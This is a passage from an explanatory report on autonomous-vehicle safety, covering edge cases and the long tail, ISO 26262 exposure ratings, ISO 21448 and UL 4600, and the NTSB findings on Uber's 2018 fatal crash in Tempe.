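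The 0.03% is therefore the combined share of everything the reviewers kept, not a limit on each kind of situation. The filters also select by type of situation rather than by frequency. The types include lane merges on freeways, groups of cyclists and complex interactions at stop signs, any of which a city driver might meet within a week. The selection seems to depend more on difficulty than on rarity. At that share, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles annually, and on similar roads Waymo's driverless fleet would have covered more than 50,000 by the end of 2025.

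Severity affects other parts of the dataset, though not the 0.03% figure. To compare their clips with other collections, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, give each scene a "rarity score" from 0 to 100. They prompted the model to consider risk and complexity as well, so a scene could get a higher rarity score because it was dangerous.

Human raters also graded possible paths for the car in each clip. They started at 10 points and deducted 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A path that ends in a collision therefore loses 2 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and is also inefficient, unless raters found other faults in it.

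Other researchers have adopted the same mixture of meanings. *HERMES* (2026), which builds on Waymo's clips, describes those clips as rare, safety-critical and under-represented in standard datasets, although a situation can be any one of these without being the others.

Others in the industry talk mostly about how odd a situation is. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. He thinks that general vision software handles such cases fairly well, and that situations that require reasoning about human behaviour are harder. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Motional built a search system called Omnitag to find it.

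Neither of them mentioned severity. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, came closer by describing edge cases as odd situations that the car must still handle safely. Tech Brew doesn't count Waymo's trouble with school buses as an edge case, because the buses are relatively common, but Koopman's definition would include it.

Tesla has treated the long tail as an obligation, at least when speaking to other engineers. Datagen's *Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Production* quotes a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of artificial intelligence, from 2020, the year Tesla first released FSD Beta. He said that a company with a product in customers' hands has to work through the long tail, and that "You cannot do just 95% and call it a day." This standard concerns coverage and doesn't distinguish failures that annoy passengers from failures that kill them.

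### The heavy tail

The long tail, which Koopman usually calls a heavy tail, consists of so many kinds of rare event that together they make up a large share of what happens. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. It then meets a surprise every 100,000 miles on average (100 million ÷ 1,000). If engineers fix one kind, that average rises to only about 100,100 miles.

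Developers can fix more than one edge case, but how much that helps depends on how many kinds there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a surprise every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every surprise that comes up.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
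| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Distance between any two surprises, before testing | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between any two surprises, after the fixes | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

In the world with many kinds, the tests turn up about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of them different. Fixing these leaves 99,000 kinds, so a surprise still occurs about every 1.01 million miles (100 billion ÷ 99,000). The car is about as dangerous as before, after what Koopman estimates is the equivalent of about 25 round trips on every road in the world. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that, for this reason, a simple "drive/fail/fix" process might never reach acceptable safety.

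These invented numbers can't be used to tell which world real cars drive in, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. A developer could look for evidence by counting repeats. Out of 1,000 surprises, about 900 would be repeats if there were only 100 kinds, but only about five would be if there were 100,000. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman suggests tracking how often new surprises appear. If a car goes a million miles without one, more driving may no longer be worth the cost, but the list of surprises may still be far from complete.

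Edge cases are likely to come in many kinds. According to *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rare problems are mostly combinations of conditions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. For example, 20 conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations.

In the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a reader objected that big technology companies build very complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The reply was that their software is full of bugs and doesn't need to be highly reliable, whereas cars do. Russell Ong, who works for the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that traditional car companies have learned to aim for about 99.997% rather than 99.9%. The higher target allows about a thirtieth as many failures, whatever he was counting.

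Simulation makes it cheaper to test a known situation, but developers have to think of the situation first. Koopman describes a self-driving test car in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. The developers could have simulated a billion miles without kangaroos and still missed the fault.

The arithmetic also assumes that surprises come one at a time. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a blizzard or a night of Halloween costumes can affect many cars in a fleet at once. A company that plans to fix each fault after it first appears may have dozens of incidents before the fix is ready.

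### Do models generalise?

The calculation for many kinds of edge case assumes that fixing one kind does not help with the others. Developers hope this assumption is wrong. Olson agrees that nobody can collect every situation in advance. But a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can reason through an unfamiliar scene despite having little experience. Olson argues that a car that understood how people behave would need far less data than one that had memorised examples.

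Carlson expects something similar from end-to-end systems, in which a trained model turns sensor data directly into driving. He also sees a growing need for simulation and synthetic data, and cites Alpamayo, a set of AI models, simulation tools and datasets that Nvidia announced in January 2026.

Fixes would have to generalise widely to overcome the tail in Koopman's second world. If each of the 1,000 fixes covers 10 kinds of surprise, nine of them not yet encountered, the distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.11 million. It doubles to 2 million at 50 kinds per fix and reaches 10 million at 90. The dispute is therefore more about how many unseen situations a typical fix covers than about whether models generalise at all.

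Olson and Carlson gave Tech Brew arguments but no measurements. Waymo's dataset provides some mixed evidence. Xu and colleagues score a model from 4 to 10 by comparing its planned path with paths that human raters graded. Their simple baseline scored 7.14 on a separate set of long-tail clips, and 7.22 after training on the released clips. The gain is small, and because the two sets were similar, it is little evidence of how the model would handle kinds of situation that the training clips did not contain.

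They also compared systems that outside teams submitted. Three of these reason in words before they choose a path, which makes them the closest here to Olson's teenager. The best of the three, Poutine, scored 7.99, ahead of every other system they describe in detail. The other two reasoning systems scored 7.74 and 7.56. Two systems based on diffusion, a technique also common in image generation, scored 7.78 and 7.72. Poutine's lead may come partly from its training, which directly rewarded high scores on Waymo's measure.

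Driving data from other sources clearly helped the language-based systems but barely helped the diffusion-based ones, which is the better evidence for generalisation. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that reasoning in words lets a model apply knowledge from one dataset to another.

The test also doesn't measure how badly a system fails. A model that turns right when all three graded paths turn left still gets 4 points. The models only proposed paths for recorded scenes and never drove the car, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a car followed those paths. The scores date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

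Koopman doubts that retraining always fixes even the problem it targets, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses as an example. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) says that solving every edge case is infeasible and hopes that remote human assistance can help.

A car might also behave sensibly in a scene it can't interpret. Koopman was once driving toward a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something looked odd, so he slowed down, and then he saw that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he hadn't been able to see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash. A developer could turn this into a rule that the car slows down whenever the scene doesn't make sense. Such a rule would cover situations that nobody has listed, but the car would have to detect when it can't interpret a scene, and machine-learning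 systems tend to be overconfident in situations outside their training.

### "Edge case" as an excuse

In 2023, a Tesla running FSD Beta drove through a stop sign at about 35 mph during a livestreamed debate about the software. The debate was between Dan O'Dowd, a prominent critic of FSD, and Ross Gerber, a Tesla investor, who was in the driver's seat. According to The Autopian's *Tesla Using Full Self-Driving Beta Runs A Stop Sign*, the car was heading for crossing traffic when Gerber braked hard and stopped just short of a white Audi.

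Some of Tesla's supporters said the sign was hidden, one noted that the stop line was a little beyond it, and others accused Gerber of pressing the accelerator. Gerber said he had taken control 10 feet before the sign, a distance a car covers in 0.2 seconds at 35 mph. Templeton defended the rolling stop by saying that a car could brake from 5.6 mph in 1.1 feet. At the same deceleration, stopping from 35 mph would take about 43 feet.

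The Autopian calls the stop sign completely unobscured, and an earlier sign had warned drivers of it. The car's display also seemed to show the stop sign. If it did, the software had detected the sign but drove on.

Most of the definitions wouldn't count this as an edge case, because stop signs and crossing cars are common and nothing in the scene was at an extreme. The situation was critical, though. Koopman's definition would include it because the car made a mistake, but then the excuse amounts to saying that Tesla had not trained its software well enough for an ordinary stop sign.

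An article in The Autopian objects that if this was an edge case, almost everything is, since every place is unique. The objection has merit because fewer events fit a description as it becomes more detailed. Stop signs are everywhere, but the combination of a stop sign, a hedge beside it, a line slightly further on and a white Audi crossing from the side may have occurred only once. A company that chooses its description after the incident can make the event seem as rare as it likes.

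A fairer method is to define the categories beforehand, according to what the car should do. The car must stop at the sign regardless of the hedge and the Audi, so neither justifies a separate category. A road worker's paddle needs its own category because the car has to respond to it differently.

The livestream only partly supports Koopman's charge that public relations people use "edge case" to deflect criticism, because the excuses came from an investor and from fans, and The Autopian quotes no statement by Tesla. The documents for Tesla's February 2023 recall are a closer match because they described the faults as occurring in "certain rare circumstances", although they also announced a remedy.

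Engineers often use "edge case" for work they still have to do. Waymo had people sort through thousands of miles of logs to find such situations, and Motional wrote software to find them. Koopman accepts that at least some engineering teams respond seriously, but he objects to what companies say in public. An engineer may label a clip an edge case to get more clips like it into the training data, while a spokesperson may use the term with a reporter in the hope of ending coverage. The research definitions are closer to the engineer's usage. Rahmani and colleagues, like Koopman, Kane and Black, count a rare situation as an edge case only if it needs specific design attention, so a company that uses the term in their sense is admitting that its design needs more work.

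## How the automotive safety standards treat rare situations

For faults in a car's electronics, engineers usually decide how much work a rare situation deserves by using ISO 26262, which trades the frequency of the situation against the severity of the injury at a fixed rate. ISO, the international standards body, published the latest edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, in 2018 and has marked the part with the frequency and severity ratings for revision. The standard covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, but not nominal performance, meaning how well a system drives when everything in it works as designed.

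### From a hazard to an integrity level

Analysts begin with a list of situations that a car may meet during its life, including foreseeable misuse. They then work out what the whole car would do if the system under study malfunctioned. A malfunction paired with a situation in which it could hurt somebody is a hazardous event. The SAFE Consortium (2011), a European research project, gives "driving into the oncoming traffic" as an example. The analysts must ignore the system's own safety mechanisms, so a maker can't get a milder rating by pointing to a backup it plans to build. They then rate each event on three scales:

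| Class | Severity (S): the injury | Exposure (E): how often the situation arises | Controllability (C): whether people can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | So seldom as to be incredible | In general, yes |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Less than once a year for most drivers | Simply |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | Normally |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | With difficulty or not at all |
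| 4 | (no such class) | On almost every drive | (no such class) |

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) takes the frequencies for E1 to E4 from an annex to the standard, where they are guidance rather than requirements.

The three classes determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard provides a table for this, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the class numbers. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. An event with a lower sum gets no level and needs only ordinary quality management (QM). An event with a zero on any of the scales also gets no level.

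Adding the ratings makes rough sense because the scales are logarithmic. If each step up represents roughly a tenfold increase, adding steps amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, as in the calculation of expected harm. The integrity level then governs the remaining factor, the probability of failure. One step less exposure offsets one step more severity. With controllability at C3, for example, a fatal event in a situation that arises monthly gets level C, as does a severe but survivable event in a situation that arises on almost every drive.

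Krisper objects that class numbers only show order, so adding them isn't valid. He borrows an example from a US military standard that also combines frequency and severity in a table. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The table ranks the second leak as worse, although the first one loses 52.5 pounds a week. In this case the coarse classes exaggerate the rarer event, so they don't always make rare events look less important.

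Higher levels require more development work. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the level affects how developers must test and document a system and which design methods the standard recommends. For handling software errors at level C, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced service running after a fault. At level D, it also calls for independent parallel redundancy. Krisper estimates that dropping from D to C halves the development effort, which gives analysts a motive to choose the lower level in borderline cases.

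### A child in front of a stopped car

Suppose a driverless car has stopped at an intersection, a child is crossing in front of it, and a fault in the brake controller lets the car creep forward. The impact could kill the child, so the severity is S3. Nobody sits at the wheel to brake, and a small child may not jump clear in time, so the controllability is C3. With these two fixed, exposure alone decides the level. The last two columns show the levels if somebody at the wheel could normally (C2) or simply (C1) prevent the harm:

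| How often the situation arises | C3 | C2 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4, almost every drive | D | C | B |
| E3, monthly or more | C | B | A |
| E2, a few times a year | B | A | QM |
| E1, less than once a year | A | QM | QM |
| E0, incredible | No level | No level | No level |

In the C3 column, rarity lowers the level from D to A but doesn't remove the requirement. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) quotes the clause requiring developers to write a safety goal for every event that has a level. Here the goal might be "The car must not move off while somebody is in its path". This rule applies whenever somebody is in the path, however rarely that happens, and exposure only affects how rigorously developers must work to make sure the car follows it.

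Level A is not very rigorous, though. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the failure of both rear lights as an example, so a fault that could kill a child in a situation that arises less than once a year would get the same level as broken tail lights. But the level never drops below A for a situation in E1, whether it arises every two years or every two thousand. Under a pure rate target, like the one Myers and Saigol use for their risk-based criteria, the tolerance would keep growing as the situation became rarer. For fatal events that nobody can control, ISO 26262 is therefore stricter about extreme rarity than a rate target.

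The standard requires no safety goal in two kinds of case. In the first, it leaves an event to quality management even though somebody could die. This applies in E1 situations if the controllability is C2 or C1, and in E2 situations if it is C1. The second is E0, the rating analysts may give a situation they find incredible, such as an airplane landing on the highway, if they record their reason. The standard sets no numerical border between E1 and E0. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise estimated that such a collision would recur once in 10 to 100 million miles, or once in 1,000 to 10,000 years for somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year. One analyst could call that very improbable and have to write a safety goal, while another could call it incredible and not have to.

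Low exposure removes the safety goal only when the event is also somewhat controllable, so it matters who counts as being in control of a driverless car. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* expects automation to push some systems to higher levels, since drivers will be less available to help. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes judging controllability partly by the car's ability to fall back to a safe state and by how well other people can predict what it will do. Under the proposal, neither factor may offset severity or exposure, but in an E1 situation, evidence that moves an event from C3 to C2 is enough to remove the safety goal. Crediting the car's own fallback also seems hard to reconcile with the rule that analysts ignore a system's own safety mechanisms, unless the fallback belongs to a separate system.

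### Splitting one situation into many

Exposure depends on how finely the analyst describes the situation. Suppose an average driver stops for a crossing child twice a month, or 24 times a year. That is E3, which with S3 and C3 gives level C. Now suppose the analyst splits this situation by how the child is travelling (walking, cycling or riding a scooter), the light (day, dusk or night), the road surface (wet or dry) and the side the child comes from (left or right). That makes 36 situations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2). If they are equally common, each arises about twice in three years, which is E1 and gives level A, even though the driver still stops for 24 children a year. If the event had been C2, the same split would have lowered it from level B to quality management, leaving no safety goal.

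In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues analysed a driverless truck that follows roadworks along the hard shoulder of German motorways. They warn that very detailed scenes are less probable than general ones, which lowers the exposure rating and the integrity level. They kept their own categories almost binary. The weather, for example, was either valid or invalid for the truck.

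ISO 26262 prohibits this kind of splitting. Developers must make sure that the detail in their list of situations doesn't inappropriately lower the level of a safety goal, and a note suggests that they combine similar situations. Deciding which situations are similar is harder. A common precaution is to take the highest level in a group of related events, but this doesn't help after a split because all 36 events are at level A.

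As with edge cases, added detail justifies a separate category if it changes what the car must do, and for a risk rating also if it changes the harm. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) complains of level C ratings that came mostly from high exposure, since cars are on city roads all the time. A malfunction at high speed on a city road is much less likely, because speed limits and corners keep cars slow there. Speed matters a great deal to the harm, so this narrower description seems fair. In the example of the child, the car must stay put whether it's dusk or noon, so the lighting doesn't justify a separate event. (It might if the hazard were that the cameras fail to see the child.)

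Analysts can also assign different exposure classes to the same situation without splitting it. The standard lets them measure exposure as a frequency or as a share of operating time, and Krisper warns that switching from one to the other can change the class entirely. For example, drivers come to a stop sign on almost every drive, which is E4 by frequency. But a car that makes ten three-second stops an hour is stationary at stop signs for 30 seconds, or 0.8% of the hour, and the annex puts anything under 1% of operating time in E2. With S3 and C3, measuring by frequency gives level D, while measuring by time gives level B.

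In a doctoral dissertation, Kemmann attributes some of the inconsistency to language, because analysts describe situations in ordinary words and then estimate how likely a situation is from that description. The annex also lists example situations with suggested classes, but according to *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014), these examples can lead to an exposure value that is too high or too low.

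*SAFARI* (2026), a test of language models on this kind of analysis, suggests that crude rules work worse for exposure than for severity or controllability. It compared 18 language-model set-ups with a simple program that started every city street and highway scenario at an exposure rating of E4 and every parking scenario at E3. The program did better than 12 of the set-ups on severity and 13 on controllability, but worse than all 18 on exposure.

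### A driver's year and a fleet's year

The annex defines the exposure classes by how often one driver meets a situation. A situation that arises once in 20,000 miles is E1 for somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year, because they meet it about once every two years. If a company runs 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, each robotaxi meets the situation two or three times a year, which is E2. The whole fleet meets it 7,500 times a year, or about 20 times a day, but the classes don't account for how often a fleet meets a situation.

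ISO 26262 tells analysts to disregard how many vehicles carry the system when they rate exposure. This stops the maker of an optional extra from claiming low exposure because few buyers order it, but it also means that a larger fleet doesn't raise the exposure class.

A defender of the standard could reply that the same is true of ordinary cars. If a million private owners buy one model, their cars encounter the situation 500,000 times a year, but it is still rare for each car. This reply is sound for random faults. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* describes exposure as being in a situation that can be hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode". A wire breaking in the brake controller hurts the child only if it breaks during the few seconds while the child is crossing, so nearly all of the 7,500 encounters would end without harm.

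The reply is much weaker if the situation itself causes the mistake. If the software misreads a certain kind of scene, it may do so in all 3,000 cars every time, and the number of failures could come close to the number of encounters. ISO 26262 covers software bugs as well as broken parts, so it applies to some of these mistakes, but many arise in software that works exactly as its designers specified.

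Averages also hide differences between places. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that exposure to snow depends on the season, and that how often people cross the street varies with time and place. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly distinguishes the average safety of a fleet from the safety of one particular vehicle. A robotaxi that operates near schools in the afternoon will encounter far more children crossing the street than the average driver does.

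### ISO 21448: harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO first published it as a provisional document, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), then replaced that with a full standard (ISO, 2022). Zhang and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it follows its specification perfectly. That assumption can fail for an automated car because the specification doesn't cover some condition, or because a function has limits that no repair would remove, as machine-learned functions often do. Tesla's rolling stop probably falls under ISO 21448, since the software did what Tesla had specified.

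The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario involving a road worker's stop paddle can pass through three of these areas. It starts in area 3, when the developers haven't thought of it and the car would treat the paddle as a fixed sign. Once a test driver reports it, it moves to area 2. If the developers teach the car to wait for the worker, it moves to area 1. They could instead narrow the car's operational design domain (ODD) to keep it away from roadworks. Developers reduce area 2 by changing the design, and area 3 by searching for scenarios on the road and in simulation. Road testing turns up common scenarios first, so it tends to leave rare ones in area 3.

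The standard requires developers to set an acceptance criterion, such as an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers, and then argue that the remaining risk meets it. They convert this criterion into a validation target they can test, such as a number of hours without a certain error. They do not have to eliminate every scenario in areas 2 and 3, which would be impossible for area 3 because nobody can list all the scenarios in it.

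An illustration with invented numbers shows how exposure affects the target. Suppose the developers accept one severe injury in 10 million hours from cars that set off too early. Somebody is in the way in one of every 100 such errors, the car hits that person half the time, and one collision in five causes a severe injury. Multiplying these gives one severe injury per 1,000 errors:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

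The car may therefore set off too early once in 10,000 hours. If it drives 30,000 hours without doing so, the developers can be about 95% confident that it meets the target. If people were in the way only a tenth as often, the car could make the error once in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours without it would be enough. The less often people are in the way, the more often the car may make the error and the shorter the test, as under any rate target. The test hours also have to resemble the driving the car will do, since 30,000 hours in sunshine provide little evidence about driving in snow.

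*Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. Developers who use the ISO 26262 ratings will therefore face the same uncertainty about exposure. They can't rate exposure directly for scenarios in area 3, because they don't know what those scenarios are. They can only estimate total exposure to them from how often new ones still turn up.

### UL 4600: an argument that developers must keep up to date

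The American standards organisation UL published the third edition of UL 4600, its standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, in March 2023. A developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone independent must assess the safety case. The standard sets no limit on the rate of harm.

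According to *Risk Management Core*, the developer must identify and document the hazards. For rare situations, the developer must argue in the safety case that the hazard analysis, training data and tests cover the ODD well enough, including unusual objects and events, and must explain what the car does outside the ODD. The developer may still argue that a situation is too rare to matter, but an assessor can then ask for the evidence.

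For unknown situations, UL 4600 relies on feedback from the road. The developer must define safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. One claim might be that the car recognises at least 999 of every 1,000 stop paddles. If fleet data show that it recognises only 990, the claim is false, and the developer must improve the car or revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. These indicators make better use of a fleet than the exposure classes do, because 3,000 cars can disprove a claim much faster than one car can. But the developer chooses the claims, and if none of them concerns stop paddles, no indicator will reveal the problem unless the developer also counts surprises of any kind.

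Koopman and Widen (2024) think all three standards need new definitions of safety, and they base their proposals on real incidents. In one example, robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews, often without moving dangerously. An ISO 26262 analyst who considers only injuries from the car's own movement might rate a car blocking a fire engine as S0. The event would then get no safety integrity level however often it happened, so a narrow view of severity can hide a problem as completely as a low exposure rating can.

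### Should exposure count?

The main argument for exposure ratings is that they limit costs. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* warns that needlessly high ratings make safety tests more expensive, lengthen development and add protective layers that make the system more complex. Spending on very rare situations also leaves less money for everyday ones.

Aviation regulators usually assume that a condition an airplane must handle occurs on every flight. If car makers did the same and gave every situation in the ODD an exposure rating of E4, the stopped car with the child in front of it would get level D however rare it was. But so would every other event with S3 and C3, and developers could no longer use the levels to decide which of these events to work on first. Krisper wants to abolish risk matrices altogether, but this defence of exposure ratings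 relies on his point that a factor with the same value for every risk doesn't help rank them.

The critics reply that exposure ratings can make severe events look negligible, and that analysts can't look up an automated car's exposure beforehand. Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. For a car with a human driver, analysts can use statistics to estimate how often the driver needs to brake harder than that. For an automated car, the frequency depends on the software. If its designers program it to treat braking harder than 3 metres per second squared as uncomfortable, it should keep longer gaps and will seldom need to brake harder. An analyst who then rates hard braking as rare has assumed that the software drives cautiously, which is part of what the analysis was supposed to establish.

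They propose to drop the list of situations at this stage and to set a budget for each class of consequence, such as a maximum rate of deaths and a maximum rate of severe injuries. Developers then divide all conceivable incidents into types that don't overlap, for instance collisions with a pedestrian below and above 10 km/h. Each type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum rate. For every class of consequence, the contributions must add up to less than the budget:

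sum over all incident types k of (rate of this consequence from type k) < acceptable rate of this consequence

This removes the incentive to split one type of incident into many situations. If developers divide it into 36, the combined rate must still fit within the same budget, whereas under ISO 26262 each of the 36 situations gets its own, milder rating. It also means that every event that could kill somebody needs a safety goal, because every possible incident belongs to some type.

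A budget is still a rate target, so a car could stay within its budget even if it ran over every child it met in some very rare situation. Warg and colleagues would probably accept this, since they doubt that following rules such as "don't exceed the speed limit" is enough to make driving safe, or that anyone could show a set of such rules to be complete. Developers would also have to demonstrate very low rates, and they have the least data on rare situations.

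These critics still want developers to consider frequency, but to measure it and add it up instead of sorting it into classes. That would deal with split situations and with fleets, but not with the objection that some behaviour is wrong however rare the situation. On that point ISO 26262 is closer to a conditional rule than its critics' alternative, at least while an event keeps a level of A or higher. Its exposure ratings seem easiest to defend when developers use them to decide how much redundancy to add against a random fault, because the fault must coincide with the situation to hurt anyone. They are harder to defend when the situation itself triggers the mistake, or when a drop of one exposure class removes the safety goal for an event that could kill somebody.

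## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018: a situation left out of the specification

Engineers can rate a situation's exposure only if they have listed it. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk there, and Uber had not designed its software to account for people crossing without one.

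The car was a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the crash was a case of harm without a malfunction, which is the subject of ISO 21448.

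### The last six seconds

The system classified the objects it detected as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other" (unknown). It then predicted each object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its earlier positions, or tracking history. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It assigned a pedestrian an explicit goal only if there was a crosswalk nearby.

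Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its tracking history and started again. This happened repeatedly as Herzberg crossed:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects her; the car is at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No history after the change |
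| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | History lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; a 1-second delay before braking begins |
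| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator starts to steer; the car is at 39 mph |

Herzberg was already in the road when the radar detected her, about 350 feet ahead. Steady braking at about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the system's limit, would have stopped the car before it reached her.

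The NTSB gives three reasons why the system failed to predict her path. It never recognised her as a pedestrian, it didn't use her earlier tracking history after reclassifying her, and it couldn't assign anyone the goal of jaywalking (crossing a road where the law forbids it). The last reason is relevant even when the system classified her as a bicycle, because Uber had made a similar assumption about bicycles and vehicles, which the system expected to follow their lane.

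The system could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. But each time it changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions. If it had kept them, her steady movement across the lanes might have been enough to predict her path, even without a new goal.

### The delay and the operator

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If braking within the permitted limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the system braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed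 it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The worry is understandable, since other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018. However, the NTSB doesn't say how many of these crashes followed needless braking.

But the design did not account for severity once a crash had become unavoidable. Uber later let the brakes build up force more quickly. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had braked that way as soon as the system detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39.

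The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

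That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it seldom fails. So as developers make failures rarer, they can rely less on a human to catch the ones that remain. Uber had nevertheless gone from two operators per car to one about five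 months before the crash.

### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its software could treat a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as intending to cross. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even if braking could only make the impact less severe. Uber put a second operator back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

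Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, preventing the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, notes that this version also contained other changes, so the simulation can't show how much the new goal contributed.

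The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars on public roads to submit safety assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate them. It asked Arizona to have experts review each company's plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators before granting a permit, and it wanted other states to learn about the crash and do the same. It told Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. The recommendations concern procedures that might help a company or regulator notice that a specification has left something out, and none of them mentions crosswalks.

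### Was the crossing rare?

Herzberg's crossing broke the rules of the road. Arizona law forbids people to cross between neighbouring intersections with traffic signals except at a marked crosswalk. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing there, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

But the signs also suggest that the city expected people to cross. The median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along this stretch in 24 hours. A nearby musical event probably raised the count, and the figure doesn't show how many crossed the road. The crash records for the previous ten years listed no injured pedestrians at this location.

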